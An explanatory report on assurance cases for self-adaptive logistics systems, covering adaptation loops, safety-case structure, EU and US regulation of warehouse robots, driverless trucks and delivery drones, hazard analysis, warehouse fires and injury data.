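# Assurance cases for self-adaptive autonomous systems in logistics

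## Self-adapting logistics systems and assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the requirement is safety. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) lists nuclear energy, medical devices, air traffic control and defence among the fields that use assurance cases. Developers of driverless trucks now write them too. Many of the machines that move goods are self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and their surroundings and change their own settings, structure or behaviour while in use. This makes the argument harder to write, because test results may no longer apply once the machine has changed.

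### Robots, trucks and drones

Most warehouse mobile robots bring goods to people. A low robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a worker takes out the item a customer ordered. Amazon had more than a million robots in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with an Amazon vice-president. Most of them transport things, and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp an item or a parcel. Proteus, which Amazon calls its first fully autonomous mobile robot, moves heavy carts through open areas where employees walk.

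Yard vehicles move trailers between a depot's gate, parking rows and loading docks, and port vehicles carry containers between the quay and the stacks. Both usually drive slowly on private ground, though often among human drivers and pedestrians.

Driverless trucks run mostly on highways, along known routes. Aurora Innovation, an American developer, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous vehicles by June 2026, as Paxton reports in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). This is a small total for freight, since a single long-haul truck with a human driver commonly covers around 100,000 miles a year. Delivery drones fly small parcels to homes. Amazon wants its Prime Air drone service to reach communities with 30 million customers by the end of 2026, according to a summary by Market Inference (2026), but this target doesn't show how many parcels the drones deliver now.

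### An illustrative warehouse

The worked examples from here on use a fictional warehouse with invented figures. It has 200 mobile robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, for a total of 1.2 million robot-hours a year, or about 23,000 a week. The robots share the floor with 60 pickers, the workers who collect items for orders. Software called a fleet manager assigns the robots tasks and routes, and sets a speed limit for each aisle using a learned model that predicts congestion. A weekly job retrains the model on recent traffic, so each version is in use for at most about 23,000 robot-hours before the next is ready.

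### How a fleet adapts

Engineers usually divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder et al., 2015) distinguishes the managed system, which does the work, from the controller, which changes the managed system when conditions change. In the warehouse, the robots are the managed system and the fleet manager is the controller.

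The controller runs the MAPE-K loop, in which it monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes each phase for robots in general. In the illustrative warehouse, the loop responds to a traffic jam as follows.

1. Monitor. The fleet manager collects every robot's position, heading, destination and load.
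2. Analyse. It works out how much time the robots lose to one another. Suppose that trips through one aisle take 50 seconds on average and would take 40 if the robots could pass through each other. The delay is (50 − 40) / 50, or 20% of travel time. The congestion model then predicts whether the jam will grow.
3. Plan. The fleet manager compares ways to relieve the aisle, e.g. sending some robots by another route, or changing a speed limit.
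4. Execute. It transmits the new routes and limits, and the robots follow them.

All four phases draw on the shared knowledge: the floor map, the congestion model, records of past trips and the results of earlier rerouting. The cycle then has to repeat, because rerouting may only move the jam elsewhere. Rerouting may also send more robots down an aisle full of pickers, so a change made to save time can alter the risk to people.

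The delay measure in the second step comes from *DeepFleet* (2025), in which Amazon Robotics describes four models that predict how warehouse robots move. Dense traffic produces congestion, deadlocks (robots that block each other so that none can move) and waves of stopping and starting. These problems can have causes other than traffic. Huxiu reports that in early 2025, Amazon's Vulcan picking arm could not plan a way to take an item on about 19.4% of requests, so a person had to take over and the shelf had to make extra journeys.

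Amazon Robotics tested how well its models predicted the next 60 seconds of robot movement on seven warehouse floors excluded from the training data. The most accurate model overall considers each robot together with its nearest neighbours. It was trained on about 5 million robot-hours, equivalent to about four years of traffic in the illustrative warehouse. Its predicted delay had a relative error of 3.4%, or about 0.7 percentage points on a true delay of 20%. A model that treated the floor as an image, with one pixel per location, had a relative error of 187%. The tests measured prediction, not rerouting or rescheduling, which Amazon Robotics sees as possible uses. Amazon reports that DeepFleet improves robot travel time by 10%, but that figure comes from a company announcement.

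Adaptation also happens below the level of the fleet manager. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar et al., 2026) describes an industrial fleet in which a global planner chooses routes on a fixed map while a local planner keeps adjusting each robot's path around moving obstacles. The same research project adds a phase to the adaptation loop, between planning and execution, in which software checks a proposed change against the safety requirements.

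### Four kinds of change

A logistics system can change in service in four ways, and they differ in who makes the decision.

The most frequent adaptations change settings in service, such as a route, a speed limit or the priority of a task. Calinescu and colleagues give a worked example with an underwater survey vehicle, whose controller picks the vehicle's speed and switches its sensors on or off. The vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Where several combinations satisfy both requirements, the controller chooses the one that minimises *w*₁*E* + *w*₂/*s*, where *E* is the energy used, *s* is the speed, and the two weights reflect how much the owner values saving battery and finishing early. Applying the requirements first prevents the controller from trading them against battery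 use or speed. A fleet manager that combined pickers' safety and parcels per hour in one weighted sum could trade a little of one for a little more of the other, which its supplier would find very hard to defend.

Reconfiguration after a fault changes which components the system uses. If a sensor on the underwater vehicle fails, the controller looks for another combination of sensors and speed. If it has no acceptable combination two seconds after a change in the sensors, it must cut the speed to zero. In the warehouse, the fleet manager might take a robot with a damaged sensor out of traffic and give its tasks to others. Stopping is a reasonable fallback there, but it is much worse for a truck in a highway lane, and a drone over a street needs somewhere to land.

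The system makes both changes on its own, but it must stay within the permitted adaptation range, the set of changes it may make without new human approval.

Retrained models are less clear-cut. Retraining refits a model's parameters to recent records, which can change the system's response to every later situation, including those it had handled well. The improvement can be modest. Huxiu reports that Amazon's Robin arm picked up parcels successfully 93.73% of the time with a model trained on its own picking records, against 92.28% with the conventional strategy. A scheduled job can train a new model with nobody present, but a person should approve putting that model into service unless the permitted adaptation range expressly covers it. Companies do not always make the distinction between training and deployment clear. Amazon describes DeepFleet as AI that "learns and improves over time",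 which does not specify whether anyone approves each version.

In a supplier update, the company that builds or updates the system changes its software, hardware or both, and the system has no part in the decision. Aurora (2026) announced a large update, with second-generation hardware and new software on a different truck platform. An update can also replace the controller or widen the permitted adaptation range, so it can change the rules for every other kind of change.

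### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has to show why the evidence supports its conclusion, so a collection of test reports alone is not enough. The case is built from five kinds of element. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, e.g. that a robot stops within a certain distance. Reasoning explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. Context specifies the setting in which a claim holds, and an assumption is a statement accepted without proof. Evidence is the test result, analysis, proof or operating record that supports the lowest-level claims.

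Many companies draw these elements in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram language. In GSN, a claim is called a goal, a step of reasoning a strategy and an item of evidence a solution. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and one with a hollow head means "in the context of". A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the notation with the software of a heating system. The top goal is that the system is safe at all times. The strategy divides the argument between the software's two functions, control and monitoring, with a goal for each and a third goal that the two functions are independent. Simulation, testing and formal proof supply the evidence. The third goal is needed because, without independence, a single fault could disable both the control function and the monitor that should catch the fault.

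A similar argument for the illustrative warehouse, written out as text, could have five claims:

- Goal 1: The moving robots are acceptably safe for the pickers on the floor.
  - Context: 200 robots, 60 pickers, and a speed limit for each aisle set by the fleet manager.
  - Assumption: pickers enter the aisles only on foot.
  - Strategy: argue separately about speed, detection, braking and faults.
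- Goal 2: No robot exceeds the limit in force in its aisle.
  - Solution: results of speed-control tests.
- Goal 3: Every robot detects any picker in its path who is within range of its sensor.
  - Solution: results of detection trials with people and dummies.
- Goal 4: At every limit that the fleet manager can set, a fully loaded robot can stop within the range of its sensor.
  - Solution: results of braking tests.
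- Goal 5: A robot whose sensor fails stops at once.
  - Solution: results of tests in which engineers disable the sensor on purpose.

The layout makes it easier to find what is wrong. Goals 2 to 5 can all be true while Goal 1 is false, because a picker may step out from behind a shelf when the robot is already too close to stop. Engineers call a specific reason like this a defeater. More braking tests would not remove it, because the braking evidence is sound and the fault is in the strategy, which left out blind corners. The supplier would have to add a claim about them, perhaps with a lower speed limit near the ends of aisles. A real case would also cover falling loads, battery fires and maintenance staff.

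### Who writes a case and who relies on it

The supplier usually writes most of the assurance case because it holds the design documents and test results. The operator, which runs the system at its site and is responsible for the people exposed to it, adds what the supplier cannot know, such as the state of the floor, the shift pattern and the pickers' training. Someone outside the project should then review the whole case: the operator's own safety engineers, an independent assessor or, where the law requires it, a public authority. The manager who approves the start of operation relies on the reviewed case, as do insurers, customers and above all the pickers, although few pickers will read it.

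In driverless trucking, much can depend on the supplier's own assessment of its safety case. Kodiak, an American developer, put its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks at 93% complete in September 2026 and planned to begin commercial service by the end of the year, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports. The percentage measures progress through Kodiak's own plan, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the remaining 7% is paperwork or the hardest claim. Aurora (2025) similarly tied an operating decision to its safety case. It planned to haul freight without an observer, whom a partner had requested, once it had closed the safety case for the trucks concerned.

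### Why a case for a fixed design goes out of date

Engineers gather most of the evidence for a conventional machine before it enters service, and the evidence stays relevant because the design stays the same. Cheng and colleagues point out that a self-adaptive system has to meet its requirements before, during and after every adaptation. Test plans tend to miss the period during adaptation. For example, while the fleet manager is lowering a speed limit, some robots in an aisle may already have the new limit and others may still be driving at the old one.

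Testing every configuration in advance is rarely possible. A floor with ten aisles and three possible limits per aisle has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of limits, and differences in routes, loads and the positions of people add more configurations.

Each kind of change undermines a different part of the small warehouse argument. If the fleet manager chooses a limit above those in the braking tests, Goal 4 loses its evidence. If a reconfiguration switches a robot to a backup sensor, Goal 3 loses its evidence, because the trials used the main sensor. A retrained congestion model leaves the sensors and brakes unchanged, but it may send far more robots into aisles where pickers work, so that people step out in front of robots more often than was expected when the case was written. A supplier update that lets robots carry heavier loads lengthens their stopping distance. The document on file does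 not change, so it describes a system that the operator no longer runs.

Calinescu and colleagues adopt the view that an assurance case should be "a living, cradle-to-grave document". Some checks are also easier once a system is running, because many quantities that are open at the design stage then have known values, which leaves software far fewer possibilities to check. Cheng and colleagues add that some properties, such as delay, are easier to measure on a running system than to predict.

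Calinescu and colleagues propose a method in which engineers write a partial assurance case before deployment, following a reusable argument pattern, and software generates the missing evidence each time the controller selects a new configuration. The researchers tried it on two proof-of-concept systems, an underwater vehicle and a currency-trading service, and they assume that the managed system and its requirements are already correct. In a warehouse, this would mean assuming that the brakes and sensors work correctly. The method deals only with choices of settings and components, so an operator would still need separate evidence for each retrained model and each supplier update.

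## What law and standards require

The amount of evidence a company must produce about a changed machine depends on where the machine operates. The law treats a warehouse robot as machinery, a driverless truck as a motor vehicle and a delivery drone as an aircraft. Some of the rules require a safety case, while others accept a technical file or the manufacturer's declaration. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but regulators, insurers and courts often use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

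### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, a date unchanged in the consolidated text of May 2026. It excludes aircraft and vehicles that need EU road approval, but it covers warehouse robots and can cover yard vehicles that stay on private ground. Robots that a supplier placed on the market under the old directive before January 2027 may stay on sale. The date applies to each robot rather than each model, so a fleet delivered in two batches could come partly under each law.

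The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, remove or reduce them, compile technical documentation and declare that the machine conforms. The law does not require a safety case, but the risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, and risks from interactions between machines that work together as a whole. A safety case for an adaptive fleet would also have to cover both. The supplier in the warehouse example would therefore have to consider what 200 robots do when the fleet manager reroutes them, as well as how one robot brakes.

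The requirements for control systems in the Machinery Regulation come close to a legal version of the permitted adaptation range:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor the people working with it may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
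- Software that performs safety functions in such a machine must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years. If the weekly congestion model counted as safety software, the log would cover about 260 versions.

National authorities can request these records to check conformity, but nobody has to submit them routinely. A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine presents a risk must inform the authorities immediately.

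### When an outside body must assess the machine

Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. For six categories, the Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The two categories that involve machine learning are safety components that use it to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", and machinery with such systems built in. For that machinery, the notified body assesses only those systems.

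The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, as Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial compliance blog, points out. The text supports two readings. A supplier could argue that a model frozen between weekly releases does not evolve by itself, while an assessor could reply that the system includes the weekly retraining job and therefore does evolve.

Suppliers have more control over whether the learned model ensures a safety function, which is a function that carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. If the illustrative fleet manager protects pickers by lowering the speed limit wherever its model predicts a crowd, the model ensures a safety function, and the supplier should expect to need a notified body. If each robot's own sensor and brakes protect pickers at every speed limit the fleet manager can set, the model only relieves congestion, and the supplier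 has a good argument for assessing the robots itself.

The blind corners in the earlier example weaken that argument because the sensor may detect a picker there too late. A fixed low speed limit near the ends of aisles, which the learned model cannot change, would restore the argument.

Where a notified body is necessary, the manufacturer can choose to have it examine a specimen and certify the type, approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system, or verify each machine individually.

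### When a modification makes the operator a manufacturer

A company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including a new conformity assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
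2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It calls for new guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

If the operator of the illustrative warehouse mounts taller racks on 20 robots without consulting the supplier, and has to add counterweights to stop the robots tipping over, it becomes the manufacturer of those 20 robots. It does not become a manufacturer by choosing another speed limit within the range that the supplier planned for.

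A retrained congestion model that sends twice as many robots among the pickers may not count either, even though the risk has risen, because the supplier planned the retraining and the remedy may be a new routing rule rather than a guard. The fourth condition depends on the type of remedy, so a large increase in risk can fall outside the definition, which is a serious gap for fleets whose main hazards come from software.

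An operator can also become a manufacturer without modifying anything. A company that builds robots for its own use has the same duties as one that sells them. A group of machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole also counts as machinery, so an operator that connects several suppliers' robots to one fleet manager should specify in the contract who is responsible for the combined system.

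### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. Originally, AI used as a safety component in machinery could come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, as the law firm Cooley explains. An amending law removed most of this overlap. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety in standards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the amendments were in force.

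The requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now be only in the Machinery Regulation, and KAN notes that the European Commission is to write them. Suppliers know which law will apply, but they can't treat its current text as the final list of requirements.

The AI Act's high-risk duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into other regulated products and on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. A European Parliament summary also records a narrower definition of "safety component".

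The 2027 date can still matter in a warehouse, because Annex III includes AI that allocates work to people based on their individual behaviour. If the fleet manager also assigned the 60 pickers tasks according to their past speed, that function could be high-risk, whatever the status of the software that steers the robots.

### Standards for warehouse robots

ISO 3691-4 (second edition, 2023) is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include most mobile warehouse robots. It sets requirements for braking, speed control and the detection of people, specifies reliability levels for the safety functions, and describes how to verify them. It does not apply in areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards, so the operator has to control access and train the pickers.

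The operator also has to prepare the floor. The standard divides the floor into zones based on access and the free space beside a robot's path, which is normally at least half a metre on each side. Where there is less space, the robots need further protective measures, such as a lower speed.

In the United States, the R15.08 standards for industrial mobile robots cover manufacturers in Part 1 (2020) and companies that integrate robots into a working system in Part 2 (2023). A third part is planned for users. Both R15.08 and ISO 3691-4 rely on risk assessments and verification tests. These can serve as evidence in a safety case, but neither standard requires one.

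No US authority approves warehouse robots before use, but employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Inspectors can cite published standards to show that the industry recognises a hazard.

In the EU, a machine that meets a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An operator should ask the supplier which edition of the standard it used and whether the EU has listed that edition under the new Regulation.

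### Driverless trucks

#### UL 4600 and the UN regulation

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard, first published in 2020, for evaluating autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists subjects that the case must address, along with common mistakes in arguing about them. It sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles. The developer audits its own case, and an independent assessor reviews it. After a change, the developer must analyse how it affects the case and update the case. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether particular claims still hold.

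The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems makes a safety case part of the legal process. It has two matching versions, one for places such as the EU, where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has helped shape the second version, which *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) calls the 2026 global technical regulation.

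A manufacturer needs three things under the UN approach:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's organised way of finding and controlling risks from development through to operation
- a safety case for the driving system
- a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting serious occurrences, with periodic reports as well

Each country decides whether and when to apply the regulation, so its existence does not by itself allow a truck onto the road.

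#### US federal plans

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal rule requires a safety case. The Transportation Department's national strategy of 3 September 2026 does not change this. Fischer describes it as guidance that creates no new obligations. Defect investigations, recalls and crash reporting continue.

In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation promises the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles. NHTSA is preparing an advance notice on minimum performance standards and expects to identify driving competencies that testers can assess with objective, repeatable tests. An advance notice invites comments before the agency makes a formal proposal, so binding standards will still take some time.

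Fischer lists two other plans that matter for freight. The federal agency for truck and bus safety is drafting amendments to its rules for companies that operate automated trucks, and NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which should cover remote operation, software updates and safety management systems. In October, NHTSA proposed to allow lights that show a vehicle is driving itself and to drop unnecessary manual controls, as Garner-Bunch reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (2026).

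#### California and the Teamsters' suit

States control licensing, registration and traffic law. California did not allow tests of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) until its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed the rules on 28 April 2026. The new rules let companies apply for permits to test and to deploy driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The DMV's 2025 draft required 500,000 test miles for heavy trucks at each stage, and a safety case before a company could test or deploy without a driver. Permit holders report collisions to the DMV and need an amended permit before they operate outside the approved conditions.

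Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel. The trucks also may not test on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or below, except on a direct route between destinations.

On 5 August, days before the DMV granted the permits, the union body Teamsters California (2026) sued the department in Alameda Superior Court, asking a judge to repeal the regulations. Popa reports that the union argues the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks and failed to weigh the risk to other road users properly. The case is mainly about how the DMV made the rules. A ruling for the union could remove the legal basis for the permits, but it would not decide whether either company's trucks are safe.

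### Delivery drones

In the EU, drone deliveries beyond the pilot's sight usually need an operational authorisation from a national aviation authority. The drone company assesses the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, commonly using the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). The two results determine an assurance level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence for each safety measure. The resulting documentation resembles a safety case, although the rules do not require that form. A significant change to the operation or its safety measures requires an updated authorisation.

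In the United States, companies that fly paid drone deliveries beyond the pilot's sight have generally needed an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), plus exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, to replace much of this case-by-case process. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards, and the FAA would authorise the companies that fly them.

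### The duties compared

| Rules | Is a safety case required? | Who assesses? | What happens after a change? | What must companies report in service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | No, but technical documentation with a risk assessment | Manufacturer, or a notified body for self-evolving safety functions | New conformity assessment if the modification is substantial | Known risks, immediately; logs on request |
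| ISO 3691-4 and R15.08 | No, but risk assessment and tests | Supplier, integrator or a certifier they hire | Repeat the affected assessments and tests | Nothing to an authority |
| UL 4600 | Yes | Developer and an independent assessor | Analyse the effects and update the case | Nothing to an authority; the developer tracks indicators |
| UN automated driving regulation | Yes | Approval authority, or the manufacturer under self-certification | Under type approval, the authority decides whether the approval still holds | Serious occurrences and periodic reports |
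| US federal vehicle rules | No | Manufacturer | No prior approval; recall if there is a safety defect | Certain crashes, and safety defects |
| California heavy-truck rules | Yes for driverless stages, in the 2025 draft | DMV, which grants the permit | Amended permit for operation outside approved conditions | Collisions |
| EU drone rules | No, but a similar risk assessment | National aviation authority | Updated authorisation if the change is significant | Safety-related occurrences |
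| US drone rules before Part 108 | No single format | FAA | New approval if the change goes beyond the existing one | Accidents and serious incidents |

### Where the rules assume a fixed design

In type approval, an authority or notified body examines one version, and the manufacturer then promises that later products will match it. A supplier that retrains a safety function every week would produce 52 versions a year and would have to tell the body about each change that could affect conformity. Assessing the supplier's quality or safety management system suits frequent changes better, because it covers how the company makes and checks them, but it provides weaker evidence about any single version, since a well-run process can still release a bad model.

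Other rules assume that somebody knows in advance what the machine will do. The zones in ISO 3691-4 depend on the free space beside a robot's path, but an adaptive fleet manager chooses paths during the shift. It would need data on where the half-metre clearance ends and would have to apply the right speed there. Many US vehicle standards assume a human driver, as Fischer notes. Manufacturers certify a vehicle when it is new, but a software update can change how it drives years later.

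The Machinery Regulation makes more allowance for change, but only for change that the manufacturer can describe at the time of sale. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to write down the speed limits, routes and retraining procedure it intends to allow. The operator benefits too, because it cannot legally become the manufacturer by making a planned change. A manufacturer could try to exploit this by declaring almost every change "planned", but its risk assessment would then have to cover all of those changes.

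## Defining the safety claim and the permitted adaptations

The small warehouse argument started from the claim that the moving robots are acceptably safe for the pickers. No test result could contradict that claim, because it leaves open how much risk is acceptable, over what period and after which changes. A testable version would be:

*For 12 months from approval, the 200 robots and their fleet manager, operating in the picking hall under the listed operating conditions and changing only within the permitted adaptation range, expose each of the 60 pickers to a risk of robot-caused death of at most 1 in 100,000 per year.*

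A reviewer can check each part of the claim. The system includes the fleet manager because a claim about the robots alone would leave out the software that decides how many of them drive among the pickers. The claim covers only one year, so the operator must then revisit the case even if nothing seems to have changed.

The operating conditions might be a dry floor, loads of up to 500 kg, a working wireless network and trained pickers on foot. They should also explicitly include or exclude the weeks before Christmas, when temporary staff join. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) argues that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so its writers should state what it does not guarantee. These limits are easier to state indoors. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of mobile robots in open work yards with cyclists,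 where engineers can hardly foresee every relevant situation. A yard operator may do better to keep cyclists out than to try to describe everything they might do.

Technicians, cleaners and firefighters need separate claims because they encounter the robots in different circumstances. For a driverless truck, the people exposed include everyone else on the road, and it is more natural to measure risk per mile than per hour.

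### Finding the hazards

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to harm if the surroundings are at their worst, e.g. a robot travelling too fast to stop for a person nearby. Traditional hazard analysis looks for broken components. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, point out that most earlier methods for self-adaptive systems also assume that the controller carries out its adaptations correctly. They extend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control and so can find hazards in which every component works. It has four steps:

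1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which part commands which and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller sends it, fails to send it, sends it too early or late, or ends it too soon or too late.
4. For each dangerous case, work out how it could arise.

In the illustrative warehouse, one command is "lower the speed limit in aisle 4".

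| What goes wrong | Possible cause | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet manager does not send the command | It has lost track of a picker | A robot hits the picker |
| Some robots receive it late | Weak wireless signal | A fast robot runs into a slow one and drops its load |
| The command ends too soon | The position data are out of date | Robots speed up with a picker still in the aisle |
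| The fleet manager sends it needlessly | The congestion model predicts a crowd that isn't there | Robots queue back across an exit |

Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems. For the underwater vehicle described earlier, they found 3 hazards, 45 unsafe commands or omissions, 60 scenarios and 50 safety measures. They did the analysis themselves and usually wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe command or omission. These counts give an idea of how much work the method takes, but nobody has yet compared the extended method with ordinary STPA on the same system.

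A dropped load can hurt people when it falls or when somebody goes in to pick it up. Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, note that warehouses often send workers to clear such obstacles and shut the robots down during the work. The hazard list should therefore cover recovery work as well as normal driving.

### Fire and blocked exits

Fire can destroy a warehouse in which no robot has touched anyone. Ocado, a British online grocer, stores goods in large grids with robots running along the top. In February 2019 one of the 500 or more robots at its warehouse in Andover, in southern England, caught fire while charging. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) sets out what happened:

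- At 01:41, arcing in the charging process started the fire. The air-sampling detectors did not detect it.
- At 02:15, an engineer saw the fire. Staff tried to deal with it themselves.
- At 02:26, the sprinklers came on. Staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time.
- About an hour after ignition, somebody called the fire service.

The fire was deep inside a grid that people could not enter, and after four days the building was a total loss. Ocado put the cost at £100 million, according to BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. The fault in the charging unit had set fire to a plastic lid on the robot. AOL's *Ocado shares drop after electrical fault revealed as cause of fire* (2019) reports that Ocado then removed the lids, added local smoke detectors and planned heat sensors for the grid. An analysis limited to the robot would have covered the charger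 and the lid but missed the detectors, the sprinkler valve and the late call, which allowed a small fire to destroy the building.

In July 2021 three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started another fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid and attributes this to fire measures, many of which followed the 2019 review. Nobody was hurt, but about 800 staff had to leave the building, and the fire took more than 13 hours to bring under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Ocado's explanation is plausible, but the company is judging its own measures, and the two fires differed in cause and time of day.

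The Erith fire began with a collision between robots. In the illustrative warehouse, a routing change that makes robots collide more often is therefore a safety matter, even in an aisle with no pickers.

Stopping every robot when an evacuation alarm sounds can be dangerous because some may block an exit. Driving them clear would put moving robots among people hurrying out. It is safer to keep escape routes free at all times, so the fleet manager should never send a robot to wait or queue there.

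### Harm from the pace of work

The fleet manager also determines how quickly shelves reach a picker's workstation, so it can contribute to injuries without any robot touching a person. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that warehouse robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 US Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The record of the working paper by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) lists the method as difference-in-differences-in-differences, which compares changes between groups instead of their levels and uses a further comparison to remove trends the groups share. This is stronger than a simple comparison of sites, but it is not an experiment.

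In the study, a severe injury is one that makes an employee miss work, such as a broken bone. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead to lighter duties. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), the increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the job less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as at other sites. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the faster pace.

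Whether total injuries rise depends on the starting mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a site has *S* severe and *N* non-severe injuries a year, and robots cause the whole difference, the total changes by 0.77*N* − 0.40*S*. It therefore rises whenever *N* is more than about half of *S*. A site with 100 of each would go from 200 injuries to 237.

Whether robotic warehouses appear safer can depend on how a serious injury is defined. Reveal, an investigative news outlet, counted injuries that led to days off or job restrictions, including many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. Engadget reports that, by Reveal's measure, the injury rate at Amazon's robotic warehouses was 50% higher than at its other warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Amazon counters with its own data for 2022, which show lower rates of both recordable incidents and lost-time incidents at robotic sites. These figures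 can't settle whether robotic warehouses are safer, because they cover different periods and use different definitions, but they are a good reason to specify in the safety claim exactly which injuries count.

A limit on deaths alone would miss most of this harm. Reveal's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives a rate of 7.7 serious injuries per 100 employees at Amazon's fulfilment centres in 2019. At that rate, 60 pickers would suffer four or five serious injuries a year. An operator also can't count on inspectors to notice the harm, because the US Government Accountability Office's *Worker Safety and Health* found that the federal workplace safety agency rarely identifies ergonomic hazards at warehouse companies. The illustrative case therefore has a separate claim about pace: the fleet manager never brings a picker more than 240 items an hour, and the operator tracks injuries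 that lead only to lighter duties.

### Asking practitioners and language models

Hazard analysis depends on someone thinking of what could go wrong. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on self-adaptive robots, tested whether language models can help engineers list what they are uncertain about, a step that comes before hazard analysis.

In *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025) gave ten large language models the requirements of four robotic systems and seven questions about uncertainty, including its sources, effects and remedies. Eight practitioners, one senior and one junior for each system, rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. For a group of three mobile robots that make indoor deliveries around people, practitioners agreed with 83–88% of the answers, depending on the model,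 compared with a range of 63–88% across all four systems. The answers also included some realistic uncertainties that the practitioners had not considered.

Agreement is a weak test, however. Two people rated the mobile robot answers, and they could judge only whether an item was plausible, not whether the list was complete. Some participants knew only development, testing or operation, and disagreed or stayed neutral on items outside their phase. This suggests that a supplier's developers should not write the hazard list without people who run the warehouse. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

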